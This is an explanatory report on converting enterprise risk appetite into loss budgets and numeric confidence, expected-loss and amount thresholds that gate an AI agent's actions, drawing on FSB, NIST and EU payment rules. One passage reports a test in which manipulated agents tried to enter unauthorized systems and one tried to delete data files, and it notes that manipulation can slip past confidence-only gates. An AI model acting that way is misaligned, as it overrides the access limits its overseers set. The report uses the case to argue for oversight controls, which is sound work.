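# Translating enterprise risk appetite into numeric action thresholds for autonomous agents

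## What risk appetite is and what an action threshold does

Risk appetite is the amount and kinds of risk an organisation is willing to take to reach its goals. A board usually puts it in words, such as "low appetite for customer harm". An action threshold is a number that software compares with a measurement of an AI agent's proposed action to decide whether to let the action run or hold it back. Companies that give agents access to payments, records and mailboxes have to turn those words into numbers, because nobody could predict or audit how a language model would apply a word like "low" from one case to the next.

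A hypothetical online retailer receives 100,000 refund requests a year and has put an agent in charge of them. Its board has stated a low appetite for customer harm and for losses on refunds. Someone at the retailer has to decide which refunds the agent may pay without human approval.

### Agents and their actions

An agent is a program built on an AI model that chooses and carries out actions through software tools. These tools set it apart from a chatbot, because an agent can pay a customer the wrong refund as well as give a wrong answer about one. Computer Weekly lists making payments and updating customer databases among the things agents do without direct human intervention. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities and international standard-setters, covers agents in its draft guidance for banks and insurers. The draft, *Sound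 Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, was released for consultation in June 2026 and defines agents as autonomous systems that can plan, reason and pursue goals made up of several tasks.

Suppose a customer writes that a lamp arrived broken. The retailer's agent looks up the order, checks it against the returns policy and produces a structured request to refund $60 to the customer's card. The model only generates text, and a separate program reads the request and calls the payment system. The refund is an action because money leaves the company. The agent may then update a database to mark the order as closed and take one lamp out of stock, and email the customer to expect the money. Those are also actions. A wrong stock figure can mislead warehouse staff for weeks before anyone notices, and nobody can recall an email the customer has read.

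Looking up the order also uses a tool, but it changes nothing, so it seldom needs its own check. The exception is looking up data the task does not call for, and the FSB suggests that firms watch for agents that open more databases or customer records than they need. An episode is the complete run, from the customer's message to the closing email.

### Three outcomes at the gate

The model proposes an action and another program executes it, so a company can check the action before it runs. This check is called the gate, and it has three outcomes.

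An action that proceeds runs at once. An escalated action waits until a human or automated reviewer approves, changes or rejects it. A blocked action is stopped without review. The retailer might let its agent pay $60 for the lamp, escalate a $700 claim for a sofa to a member of staff, and block every refund to a card that was not used to pay for the order.

Existing guidance already includes the two restrictive outcomes. In its draft, the FSB suggests that firms define some actions that agents may never take and others that need human approval. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions. In its response to the FSB's consultation, JPMorganChase lists "escalation boundaries for higher-risk actions" among its own practices. In its final guidance of October 2026, the FSB called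 on firms to set "clear, risk-based triggers" for when an agent must seek approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026).

Every escalation takes up a reviewer's time and keeps a customer waiting, even if escalating everything would satisfy the most cautious board. The FSB calls an arrangement "human-in-the-loop" when a person approves every decision, and considers it suitable where accuracy matters more than speed. In a "human-on-the-loop" arrangement, a person intervenes periodically or only where necessary, for example when the AI's output has a low confidence score. A gate with a threshold is a human-on-the-loop arrangement in which the threshold determines when a person needs to intervene.

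Blocking works best as a fixed rule that ignores the agent's confidence. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) recounts a case from the final FSB guidance in which a large life insurer tested its agents and found that people could manipulate them into trying to enter unauthorized systems. One agent tried to delete data files. A manipulated agent may assign high confidence to a harmful action, and a gate that checked only confidence would let it through.

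### Capacity, appetite, limits and profile

The most careful definitions of the board's terms come from banking. In 2011 the Financial Stability Board (FSB) reported that financial institutions had not widely adopted risk appetite frameworks that they and their supervisors could act on and measure. In response, it published *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* in 2013. The FSB had the largest institutions in mind, but four of the definitions fit a retailer almost as well.

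Risk capacity is the most risk an institution can take with its current resources before it breaches a constraint, such as a capital requirement or an obligation to its customers. For the retailer, it might be $6 million of losses in a year, the point at which it would break the terms of its bank loans. Risk appetite is the level and types of risk, within that capacity, that the institution is willing to take to pursue its strategy. A company that could survive losing $6 million is normally willing to lose much less.

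A risk limit is a measurable bound that allocates part of the risk appetite to one business line, legal entity or kind of risk. A loss budget is a risk limit for a single agent workflow, set in money per year. The retailer's loss budget for refunds is $120,000 a year. A risk profile is an assessment of the company's actual exposures at one point in time, before and after accounting for measures that reduce them. Managers compare it with the limits to see whether the company is taking the risks it intended to take.

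Other bodies use these words differently. COSO, whose enterprise risk management framework is widely used, ties appetite to the pursuit of value and keeps it "on a broad level", according to the definition quoted in PECB's *Balancing Risk Appetite and Strategy Execution* (2025). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adds "risk tolerance", which serves the same purpose as the FSB's risk limit. NIST's report *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (Quinn, Ivy et al., 2025) explains that a tolerance statement applies the appetite to a specific case. The report then uses "risk limits" to mean appetite and tolerance together. The FSB dropped "tolerance" in 2013 to avoid confusion, but uses it again in the 2026 draft.

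For an agent, whether a risk statement includes a unit and a period matters more than which word it uses. "Low appetite" includes neither. Human staff can work with such a phrase because they learn from colleagues and past cases what it means in their department. The FSB has become warier of assuming that software can do the same. Its June draft suggested adapting personnel processes to treat agents as "synthetic employees", but the October version dropped the idea. The Express Tribune quotes the FSB as explaining that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret the goals they receive in unexpected ways.

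### Confidence, calibration and expected loss

The gate works with quantities of another kind, which describe single actions.

Confidence, written p, is the estimated probability that an action or a whole task is correct. A confidence of 0.95 in the lamp refund means there is an estimated 1 in 20 chance that the retailer should not pay it.

An agent is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. If such an agent assigns a confidence of 0.90 to each of 1,000 refunds, about 900 of them will be correct.

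Expected loss is the probability of error times the error cost, (1 − p) × c_e, where p is the confidence that the action is correct and c_e is the average loss when a wrong action runs. At a confidence of 0.95 and an error cost of $80, the expected loss is 0.05 × $80 = $4.

Poor calibration directly affects the last of these figures. If the agent reports 0.95 for a large group of refunds but only 85 per cent of them are correct, the retailer expects to lose an average of $4 per refund but loses $12. The gate does not flag the error because it is comparing the numbers as designed. The score may still be useful if riskier refunds get lower values, because engineers can then recalibrate it against past outcomes. If wrong refunds score no lower than correct ones, the score cannot be used to set a threshold.

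### Thresholds on confidence, expected loss and amount

A threshold is the value at which the gate changes its decision. A company can set one on the agent's confidence, the expected loss, or the transaction amount. The retailer could let a refund proceed when confidence is at least 0.95. It could instead let a refund proceed when the expected loss is at most $4, which is what it pays to have a person review one refund (the review cost, c_r). Or it could escalate every refund above $500, whatever the agent's confidence.

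The first two rules can give different results because refunds vary in size. If every wrong refund cost exactly $80, they would be the same rule, because a 5 per cent chance of losing $80 is an expected loss of $4. The table shows the result of applying each of them alone to three refunds, assuming that a wrong refund loses the amount refunded and nothing more.

| Refund | Confidence | Expected loss | Confidence at least 0.95 | Expected loss at most $4 | Amount at most $500 |
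|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25 phone case | 0.90 | $2.50 | Escalate | Proceed | Proceed |
| $400 coffee machine | 0.96 | $16.00 | Proceed | Escalate | Proceed |
| $900 sofa | 0.999 | $0.90 | Proceed | Proceed | Escalate |

A confidence threshold is simple to explain and program, but it sends phone cases to reviewers and lets coffee machines through without review. The expected-loss threshold sends reviewers the actions that put the most money at risk. It needs a cost for each action as well as a probability, so an error in either can lead to the wrong decision. For the sofa, a confidence of 0.999 reduces a $900 exposure to an expected loss of 90 cents. At 0.99 the expected loss would be $9, and few companies have enough past cases to tell the two confidence levels apart.

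An amount threshold avoids that problem because it uses no probability. It caps the damage from any single mistake even if the agent's confidence scores are useless. However, it doesn't catch small errors that repeat. An agent that misreads one clause of the returns policy could pay out thousands of $40 refunds without any single refund coming near $500. The rules therefore work better together, with the gate escalating an action when any one of them requires it. The FSB's draft mentions low confidence scores as well as human approval or dual authorisation for transactions above a certain value.

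### From the board's statement to a working threshold

Six links connect the board's risk appetite statement to the agent's numeric action threshold. Each link involves a separate question, and different people normally answer each one.

| Link | Question | Who normally answers | At the retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | Which risks do we accept, and broadly how much of each? | Board | Low appetite for customer harm and refund losses |
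| Loss budget | How much may this workflow lose in a year? | Risk function, with senior management | $120,000 |
| Error cost | What does a wrong action cost on average? | Process owner, with finance | $80 |
| Threshold | At what value does the gate stop letting actions through? | Engineers, with the process owner | Confidence of 0.95, with a $500 cap |
| Test on data | Would this threshold have kept losses within the budget? | Engineers, with an independent check by the risk function | Past requests with known outcomes |
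| Monitoring | Does the threshold still hold? | Process owner, with the risk function watching separately | Key risk indicators, such as refunds later found to be wrong |

The units have to match from one link to the next. An annual budget of $120,000 and a cost of $80 per error allow 1,500 wrong refunds a year, or 1.5 per cent of all requests. A test can show whether an agent stays within that rate, which isn't possible when the limit is stated only as "low appetite".

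The test measures coverage, the share of cases in which the agent acts without review, and selective risk, the error rate among those cases. If the agent handles 800 of 1,000 past requests alone and gets 12 of the 800 wrong, coverage is 80 per cent and selective risk is 1.5 per cent. A stricter threshold usually lowers both. Once the agent is live, the retailer tracks key risk indicators, which show when a risk is approaching its limit, and uses the 1.5 per cent as that limit.

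Responsibility for the upper links follows the FSB's 2013 principles. The board approves the appetite statement, and the chief executive, chief risk officer and chief financial officer translate it into constraints for each business line. Business-line leaders are accountable for staying within them, while the chief risk officer independently monitors the limits and internal audit assesses the whole framework. The FSB observed that boards that approve the statement tend to understand it better than boards that only receive or note it. Quinn and colleagues extend this hierarchy one level down, to the practitioners who run individual systems and have to turn a tolerance into technical requirements. In an agent project, those practitioners are the engineers.

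Test results also have to reach management and the board. The test may show that a $120,000 budget forces half of all refunds into review, which costs more than the retailer wants to pay. The board can then accept a larger loss, or management can pay for more reviewers or a better agent. If engineers lower the threshold instead, they change the company's risk appetite without telling the board. NIST's process therefore sends system-level results to managers, who refine the tolerance, and then to senior leaders, who can revise the appetite.

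The FSB and NIST texts described so far supply pieces of this chain, but no formula for the whole chain. The FSB's 2013 principles call for measurable limits that keep risk-taking within the appetite, but leave the allocation to judgement. Quinn and colleagues provide some arithmetic, in which practitioners multiply the likelihood of a harmful event by its impact and may accept the risk if the resulting exposure is within tolerance. This is the same product as in expected loss, but it applies to a risk register entry that people revisit from time to time, whereas a gate has to make the comparison for each action before the action runs.

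The FSB's 2026 draft comes closest to describing the gate itself. It includes value limits and confidence scores but recommends no figure for either. The final version is also voluntary, and DIGIT describes it as a flexible framework that firms can adapt to their size, complexity and exposure to AI risk. NIST may provide more through the initiative on AI agent standards it announced in February 2026. The law firm Jones Walker expects that initiative to produce voluntary, industry-led guidelines.

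## Turning a board's statement into a loss budget

Management turns the board's statement into a loss budget in five steps. It separates the harms it can price from those it prohibits, chooses a measure for the priced harms, sets a yearly figure, allocates that figure to workflows, and records who approved it.

The retailer has a $120,000 loss budget for its first refund agent and now needs one for a second, which will serve its European shop. The shop receives 200,000 refund requests a year: 150,000 small, 45,000 medium and 5,000 large. The board's low appetite for customer harm and refund losses also applies there, and it has added that it has no appetite for disclosing customer data. The European agent therefore has three limits. Its expected loss may not exceed €80,000 a year, the chance of a year with losses above €400,000 may not exceed 1 in 100, and it may not disclose any customer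 data.

### Priced and prohibited harms

A company accepts some amount of a priced harm because it gets something in return. The retailer accepts some wrong refunds in exchange for fast, cheap service. A prohibited harm is one the company will not accept for any benefit.

A formula in *Beyond Code Generation* (2026), a paper on the economics of agents that write software, shows the difference. The paper treats an agent's autonomy as a privilege with a budget, and selects the plan with the highest value of

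E(V) − λC − μE(L) − νH

Here E(V) is the expected value of the work, C the cost of computing, E(L) the expected loss from failures and H the expected demand on human attention. The weights λ, μ and ν determine how much C, E(L) and H count against the value, and in the paper each organisation sets them by policy. Because μ is finite, a high enough expected value can offset any expected loss. Mandatory security and policy rules are constraints outside the formula, and the company discards any plan that breaks one, however valuable, before comparing the rest.

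*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) adds an owner for each kind of harm. Finance sets the appetite for monetary loss, the security or privacy office sets it for data exposure, and compliance sets it for breaches of rules. None of them may trade one kind of harm for another on its own. For example, if the European agent could catch more fraud by reading customers' full purchase histories, the refund manager could not approve that to save €20,000, because the decision belongs to a company-wide risk committee or the board. No one may trade away a hard limit set by the board, the lawyers or a regulator.

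A practical way to sort harms is to ask the board how many cases a year it would accept without calling them a breach. If it would accept some, the harm can be priced. Boards may be reluctant to answer candidly. The trade magazine StrategicRisk quotes a practitioner's example of a national railway operator, which could expect a bad reaction if it openly accepted any safety risk, even though it accepts some by running trains. If a board prohibits a harm only because the wording looks better, engineers will have to either build an agent that hardly ever acts or quietly ignore the rule.

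### Why "no appetite" cannot become a probability

Translating "no appetite" into a very small probability per request can leave a yearly risk that a board would accept only if it had some appetite for the loss. If an agent has a one-in-a-million chance of disclosing customer data on each request and handles 200,000 independent requests a year, the chance of at least one disclosure in a year is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^200,000, or about 18 per cent.

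Only a probability of zero would match the board's statement, and no test can show that the probability is zero. If the agent handles 10,000 representative test requests without a disclosure, the true rate could still be about 3 in 10,000, the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval. At that rate, the shop would have 60 disclosures a year.

Setting a very high error cost does not work either. If the cost is finite, the expected loss (1 − p) × c_e still falls below the threshold once the confidence p is high enough, and the gate allows the action. If the cost is infinite, the gate blocks every action unless p is exactly 1.

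In *ERM and Risk Appetite*, Boultwood and Duncan (2025) describe zero tolerance as having no threshold. Their example is the death of a worker at a large financial institution, where no one's job requires taking that risk.

"No appetite" has to become either a prohibition, which the gate enforces by blocking the action, or a preventive control, which removes the means of causing the harm. Quinn and colleagues illustrate a preventive control with an invented university whose leaders expect students to lose some laptops but have no appetite for losing sensitive data. The university accepts the loss or theft of up to 10 per cent of the laptops, because preventing it would probably cost more than the devices. This allowance applies only if the university prohibits storing sensitive data on them. The rule covers storage, which the university can control, so a stolen laptop contains no sensitive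 data.

The retailer can likewise give the European agent credentials that open only the order in question and an email tool that sends only to the address on that order. The gate can also block any message containing another customer's details.

These controls can fail, so the true probability of a disclosure is still above zero. Under the prohibition, a single disclosure counts as a breach that staff must report and investigate, and the retailer cannot offset it against an unspent loss budget. Quinn and colleagues conclude that if no affordable control is good enough, the organisation must avoid the risk, even if that means redesigning the system. The retailer might then have the agent choose from fixed templates instead of writing its own emails.

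### Choosing a measure

Harms that are given a price need to be measured in a stated unit over a stated period. Quinn and colleagues pair appetite statements with more specific tolerance statements for four other fictional organisations.

| Organisation | Risk appetite | Risk tolerance | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global retailer | Minimise disruptions to customer-facing websites | Outages of up to 4 hours for no more than 5% of customers | Number of outages a year |
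| Government agency | Protect mission-critical systems from known vulnerabilities | Patch the most severe flaws within 14 days of discovery | Acceptable harm during the 14 days |
| Internet provider | Low appetite for missing service agreements with customers | Patch on time without taking availability below agreed levels | The deadlines and levels themselves |
| Healthcare provider | Low appetite for exposures from weak access control | Multi-factor authentication on 100% of critical business applications | Acceptable exposure on other devices |

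"Low appetite" becomes a reference to other documents at the internet provider and a 100 per cent requirement at the healthcare provider. The adjective does not determine the number, so someone has to choose it. NIST's *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025) includes an email example in which the appetite is for email to work during "the large majority of a 24-hour period" and the tolerance forbids interruptions of more than five minutes in core hours. Someone had to choose the five-minute limit too, because it cannot be calculated from "large majority".

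The global retailer's tolerance has the most numbers, but it is still unclear whether its four-hour limit applies to each outage or to each month's total. Quinn and colleagues later conclude that the retailer stayed within its tolerance in a year with four outages, because no single outage exceeded either the time limit or the limit on customers affected. The longest outage lasts three hours, the most widespread affects 4.5 per cent of customers, and the four last 7.5 hours in total. Their monthly calculations, however, subtract four hours from each month's total hours, as if four hours were a monthly allowance, which would permit at most 48 hours of outages a year. If the limit applies to each outage separately, the website could go down for three hours every day, or 1,095 hours a year, and still comply.

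The FSB's rules for risk limits are meant to prevent such gaps. Limits should be measurable, frequency-based, specific to the firm's portfolio and based on forward-looking assumptions. They should not be overly complicated, ambiguous or subjective. Firms also have to weigh the number of limits against the cost of monitoring them.

The FSB also requires the appetite statement to contain measures of loss or negative outcomes "that can be aggregated and disaggregated". Money meets this requirement better than error rates do. The retailer cannot meaningfully add a 1 per cent error rate on refunds to a 2 per cent error rate on address changes, but it can add €80,000 of refund losses to €40,000 of delivery losses. It can also convert the European budget into dollars and add it to the first agent's $120,000.

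Some customer harm is hard to express in money, such as the anger of someone whose valid claim the agent refused. The FSB accepts qualitative assessments for risks like reputation, as long as the limit is still measurable. The retailer could set a separate limit on upheld complaints.

### An average year and a bad year

Expected annual loss is an average across all the ways a year could turn out, so it can be far from the loss in any actual year. In an example from Quinn and colleagues, a health information system has a 70 per cent chance of being attacked, and the attack has a 30 per cent chance of succeeding, so the chance of a breach is 21 per cent. A breach would cost about $1.3 million if it destroyed the data and $2.5 million if it disclosed them. The expected loss is therefore $273,000 to $525,000, although the organisation would lose either nothing or at least $1.3 million.

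At the European shop, an expected loss of €80,000 a year also allows for much worse years. The shop could lose nothing in four years out of five and €400,000 in the fifth. This is the worst case under Markov's inequality, which applies to any quantity that cannot be negative and limits the chance of losing €400,000 or more to 80,000 ÷ 400,000, or 1 in 5. The retailer wants that chance to be no more than 1 in 100, so it needs a second limit.

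Three hypothetical agents show how the two limits work together. Assume that every wrong refund costs €40. Agent A averages 2,000 unrelated errors a year, and agent C averages 5,000. Agent B averages only 1,000, but each year there is a 4 per cent chance that an update causes it to misread the returns policy and pay 25,000 wrong refunds before anyone notices.

| Agent | Expected loss | 1-in-100-year loss | Chance of a year above €400,000 | Result |
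|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €80,000 | About €84,000 | Practically zero | Meets both limits |
| B | €80,000 | About €1.04 million | 4 in 100 | Breaks the bad-year cap |
| C | €200,000 | About €206,000 | Practically zero | Breaks the expected-loss limit |

Unrelated errors largely average out over 200,000 requests, which is why A's and C's losses each vary little from year to year. Errors with a common cause produce the bad year. An expected-loss limit alone would not distinguish A from B, and a bad-year cap alone would let C waste €200,000 every year.

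The two limits also rest on different evidence. The retailer can estimate routine errors from past requests. It cannot estimate B's 4 per cent that way, because it would expect to see such a failure only once in 25 years. That figure has to come from judgement and scenarios, such as working out how many refunds a faulty update could affect before staff noticed. The FSB also asks for scenario and stress testing, to find out what could push a firm outside its appetite or capacity.

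The cap is a form of value at risk, a measure from financial risk analysis. NIST's *Staging Cybersecurity Risks for ERM and Governance Oversight* (2025) suggests it, along with probable maximum loss, for boards that want aggregate risk expressed in money. Value at risk does not measure how far losses could exceed the cap. A 1-in-100 chance of losing €500,000 and the same chance of losing €5 million both satisfy the retailer's limit, so the retailer also needs a ceiling on what the agent can pay out before someone checks.

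### Setting the yearly figure

Management can start from what the process already loses, since no formula produces the €80,000. Suppose wrong refunds cost the European shop about €100,000 a year when staff handled every request. A low appetite should at least mean losing no more than before, so management proposes €80,000. For the bad year, it proposes €400,000, which the shop could cover from its own profits. That is far below the $6 million loss at which the whole company would break the terms of its loans.

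Figures from other retailers can serve as a check. The FSB allows firms to refer to market practice but advises against basing limits strictly on those of peers or defaulting to regulatory limits. Quinn and colleagues recommend comparing earlier forecasts with actual losses, which they describe as common in finance but rare in cybersecurity.

A budget can also be too small. At €8,000 a year, the European agent might have to send nearly every request to a reviewer, and the retailer would lose most of the benefit of having an agent. NIST tells senior managers to check that their organisations permit neither too little risk nor too much.

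### Allocating the budget to workflows

The European shop limits expected losses in customer service to €200,000 a year. It allocates €80,000 to refunds, €50,000 to goodwill vouchers and €40,000 to delivery changes, and keeps €30,000 in reserve. The FSB wants both those at the top and the people running each business line to contribute to this allocation.

The reserve covers losses that don't belong to any single workflow. For example, one agent might refund a customer for a lamp while another sends a replacement, even though both followed their own rules. *CENTRY* (2026), a framework for estimating AI risk continuously, makes a similar allowance. It divides a system's risk budget among data, hardware and models and requires their combined risk to stay within the total. Because the division is approximate, any risk the separate estimates miss must also fit within the budget.

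A company can add expected losses across workflows, even when the workflows affect each other, as long as it counts each loss once. It can't add bad-year caps this way, because the chance of a combined bad year depends on whether the workflows fail together. Suppose refunds and vouchers each have a 1-in-100 chance of losing more than €400,000 in a year. If their failures are independent, both will exceed that amount in the same year about once in 10,000 years. If both agents run on the same model and one faulty update can break both, this could happen once in 100 years. Management therefore has to estimate the combined bad year separately, and the FSB asks firms to consider correlated and compounding risks when they set limits.

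A sensible way to divide the refund budget further, by refund size, depends on both the number of requests and the cost of errors in each group. An equal share of €0.40 per request gives €60,000 to small refunds, €18,000 to medium ones and €2,000 to large ones. Four wrong refunds of €500 would then use up the allowance for large requests.

Counting the same budget twice is a common mistake. If the refund team and the fraud team each believe the €80,000 is theirs, the shop could lose €160,000 while both teams report they are within budget. Counting the same loss twice, such as when a refund to a stolen account appears in both the fraud and refund reports, makes the shop look riskier than it is. NIST deals with duplicates by giving each risk an identifier that managers can trace to its original record, and by merging entries that describe the same event. In its example, three departments report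 the theft of confidential documents in three different ways.

Budgets can also grow unnoticed as a company adds agents. If the retailer copies the European agent and its settings to two more shops, the three agents have €80,000 each, or €240,000 in total. A limit of €0.40 per request has the same weakness, because the permitted loss doubles when the volume doubles. The FSB describes three ways to allow a larger limit in one unit: increase the firm's risk capacity, reduce risk elsewhere or transfer an unused part of another unit's limit. If the retailer does none of these, it has to divide the original €80,000 among the three agents.

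### Recording who approved it

The final step is to write a record that an auditor or a new manager can follow. The FSB wants the appetite statement to include the assumptions behind the firm's plans. The record form in Quinn and colleagues has fields for the exposure before and after controls, the planned response, the owner and a follow-up date. NIST adds that the owner needs the authority to manage the risk, and that the record should name both a role and a specific person. In NIST's outline of responsibilities, the chief operating, financial and risk officers set thresholds for high-priority risks in consultation with business leads. A short version for the European agent might look like this, with names and dates added.

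| Entry | European refund agent |
|---|---|
| Assumed volume | 200,000 requests a year: 150,000 small, 45,000 medium, 5,000 large |
| Expected loss | At most €80,000 a year |
| Bad year | At most a 1-in-100 chance of losing more than €400,000 |
| Prohibited harm | Any disclosure of customer data |
| Owners | Head of customer service for losses; head of privacy for data |
| Approval | Chief risk officer and chief financial officer for losses; board for the prohibition |
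| Reasons to reopen | Higher volume, a new model, new tools or another agent sharing the budget |

### The case against risk appetite

Some risk professionals reject this procedure's starting point. Norman Marks, a retired chief risk officer, objects in *Risk Appetite & Common Sense* to the idea of a single "amount" of risk that covers everything from employee safety to exchange rates. When he advised a non-profit that sent people into war zones, the head of its audit committee asked how much risk appetite it should have. Marks could not see how to add possible deaths to stolen food supplies, or how a risk appetite statement would help decide when to pull people out. He also finds phrases such as "modest appetite" meaningless.

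He also argues that risk appetite ignores rewards. Someone who would not bet $50 to win $50 might bet it to win $1 million, so he thinks a fixed limit makes little sense. He adds in *Revisiting the Concept of Risk Appetite* (2022) that leaders should manage the business rather than a list of potential harms.

Others besides Marks criticise the concept of risk appetite, including Marshall, Ojiako and Chipulu (2019) in the academic journal article *A Futility, Perversity and Jeopardy Critique of 'Risk Appetite'*. Alex Sidorenko, chief executive of Risk Academy, argues that non-financial companies, which would include the retailer, do not need to quantify or document a risk appetite. Marks (2019), in *Do Risk Appetite Statements Add Value?*, cites a survey by the consultancy Baringa Partners in which only about 15 per cent of respondents strongly agreed that risk appetite statements provide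 a clear link with strategy, while about 30 per cent disagreed. More than half agreed less strongly or took no side, so the survey suggests weak enthusiasm more than rejection.

Defenders of risk appetite statements value the process more than the statement itself. In a debate that Marks reports in *What is risk appetite and how does it differ from risk tolerance?*, one practitioner said the important thing is the discussion in which directors and the chief executive agree on boundaries. An article from the Global Association of Risk Professionals (GARP) warns against relying on a capable leader's instincts instead, because they are hard to audit and replicate.

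The objection to a single amount is strong for a whole company but much weaker for a refund loss budget, because refund losses are all of one kind and already in money. The war-zone example supports keeping harms separate when nobody can measure them on a common scale, as the retailer does with customer data. Rewards also matter less in each decision, since no single refund could earn the retailer a million euros. The reward is the time and money the agent saves over the year, which management can weigh when it sets the budget and whenever conditions change.

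Marks himself accepts that decision-makers need guidance, and mentions delegations of authority and stop-loss limits as ways to provide it. A threshold at the gate is a delegation of authority to software. A practitioner told Marks that many banks agree limits at board level but do not share them with everyone who runs the business day to day. Building a limit into the gate may help with this problem, because the limit then applies to every request.

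Marks's remaining objection is harder to answer. Commenting on the FSB's principles, he points out that nobody can define in advance every risk that decision-makers might take. An agent with several tools can also combine them in ways its designers did not foresee. The retailer can limit the damage by giving the European agent no budget for actions that nobody has priced. If the agent tries to send a customer a free replacement instead of a refund, the gate escalates the action even when confidence is high.

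## How finance, safety engineering and AI guidance set numeric limits

Payment companies, stockbrokers and aircraft makers already use numeric limits to decide what an automated system may do without a person checking it. An EU rule on online payments comes closest to a threshold for an AI agent, because it lets companies with less fraud skip a security check on larger payments. Limits in trading rules can stop a fast system while its losses are still small. Engineering targets are the strictest and the hardest to apply to agents, because they depend on failure rates that engineers know in advance. AI frameworks mostly leave companies to set their own limits.

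### An EU payment rule that rewards low fraud

When a customer in the EU pays online, the payment company normally has to apply strong customer authentication, which requires at least two independent kinds of proof, such as a password and a code from the customer's phone. This step delays a purchase much as an escalation delays a refund. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) lets the company skip it when a payment poses a low risk.

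A payment counts as low-risk only if the company's recent fraud rate is low enough, the amount is within a cap, and real-time analysis has found no warning sign such as malware, a known fraud pattern or unusual spending. The cap rises as the fraud rate falls, according to the bands published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. The company also has to combine several factors, including the customer's payment history, into a risk score for each payment.

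| Largest payment without the check | Highest fraud rate, cards | Highest fraud rate, credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

A company with a card fraud rate of 0.05 per cent can therefore skip the check on card payments of up to €250. To skip it on payments of up to €500, the company would have to cut its fraud rate to 0.01 per cent. The exemption does not cover payments above €500, whatever the company's fraud rate.

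The regulation lets each company choose its own cut-off for the risk score, and the regulator judges the choice by the fraud that follows. If the cut-off is too lenient, fraud rises and the company loses the right to skip the check. A board could similarly set a limit on an agent's losses and let engineers find the confidence threshold that meets it.

The definition of the fraud rate affects how strict the limit is. *Exemptions from Strong Customer Authentication*, the chapter of the regulation that contains the formula, defines the rate as the value of fraudulent remote payments divided by the value of all remote payments of the same type over a rolling 90 days. Stolen money counts even if the company later recovers it. Because the rate is based on value, one fraudulent payment of €400 counts as much as ten of €40.

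### What happens when fraud exceeds the limit

A company that exceeds a limit must tell its regulator immediately and describe how it will bring fraud down. If its fraud rate stays above the limit for two consecutive quarters, it must stop using the exemption in that band. It can use the exemption again after one quarter at or below the limit, once it has notified the regulator and provided evidence of the improvement.

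The company loses only the band it no longer qualifies for. If its card fraud rate rises from 0.05 to 0.08 per cent and stays there, it must again authenticate payments between €100 and €250 but can still skip the check on smaller ones. This gives it a reason to report honestly, since a modest breach doesn't end the exemption altogether.

An auditor also has to assess whether the fraud figures are complete and accurate. The European Commission explained that the exemption depends on meeting preset fraud rates, so someone impartial should check the data. Companies have to record the fraud rate at least quarterly, with separate figures for authenticated payments and for each exemption.

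### Where the payment bands came from

The regulation gives no calculation for its fraud rates, and they do not follow from a single tolerable loss per payment. If fraud were proportional to value, a company at the limit would expect to lose 13 cents on a €100 card payment, 15 cents on a €250 payment and 5 cents on a €500 payment. A constant expected loss of 13 cents would allow a fraud rate of 0.026 per cent in the top band, more than twice the actual limit.

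DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for technology companies, supported the idea of rewarding low fraud but asked how the European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafted the rule, had calculated the thresholds and on what evidence. Good evidence was scarce at the time. The EBA was still consulting on common reporting rules until 3 November 2017 (*CP on Guidelines on Fraud Reporting under PSD2*, 2017), and the Commission adopted the regulation on 27 November. Data covering all EU countries are available only for 2022 onwards, according to the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025) by the EBA and the European Central Bank.

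The regulation required the EBA to review the rates by 14 March 2021, but the original figures are still in force. A new Payment Services Regulation could change them. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the Council of the EU adopted its position on the new regulation on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to none. The European Parliament still had to vote on it.

The compromise text from the Council of the EU (2026) still allows an exemption based on risk analysis but contains no fraud rates. It gives the EBA a year after the regulation enters into force to draft new technical standards, including the conditions for a low-risk payment and the method for calculating fraud. According to Arthur Cox's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*, most of the regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force.

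The bands show that a limit can work without a precise derivation if companies measure the results and someone has a duty to revise the figures. They also show that a provisional number can last a long time. A retailer that picks a starting figure for its agent should decide who will review it and when.

### Fraud in payments that skip the check

In 2024, payment companies used the risk-analysis exemption for about 29 per cent of the remote card payments they did not authenticate. They rarely used it for credit transfers, and the EBA and ECB think this may reflect caution.

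Remote card payments without strong authentication had fraud rates from 0.01 to 0.17 per cent, depending on why the company had skipped the check, compared with 0.033 per cent for all card payments. The EBA and ECB suggest that fraudsters may be targeting payments that are likely to qualify for a common exemption. The overall rate also includes payments in shops, where card fraud is less common, which explains part of the gap.

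An agent's threshold can attract the same behaviour. If customers discover that the retailer's agent pays claims below $500 without human review, dishonest ones will claim $490. The retailer could not predict this from past requests, because customers made them before the threshold existed.

Credit transfers show the opposite pattern, with more fraud among authenticated payments than among exempt ones. Companies apply authentication to larger and riskier transfers, which fraudsters prefer, while many exempt transfers go between two accounts of the same person, so the EBA and ECB do not conclude that authentication fails. Similarly, a high error rate among escalated refunds would not show that the retailer's reviewers do poor work, because the gate sends them the hardest cases.

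### Applying the payment rule to a refund agent

The retailer could raise its first refund agent's cap in steps. The agent might start with refunds of up to $100, move to $250 after a good quarter and reach the $500 cap after another. Its $120,000 loss budget allows $30,000 a quarter. If losses exceeded that for two quarters in a row, the cap would drop one step.

Applying the payments method directly to refunds would be unreliable for three reasons. The first is that companies hear about much of the payment fraud because cardholders usually notice when their money is stolen, whereas a customer who receives a refund by mistake has little reason to report it. Suppose the agent handles 25,000 requests in a quarter and makes 375 errors, a rate of 1.5 per cent. If the retailer discovers only a third of them, it will measure 0.5 per cent and may raise the cap for an agent that has already used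 its whole allowance. Staff therefore need to check a random sample of the refunds the agent paid on its own.

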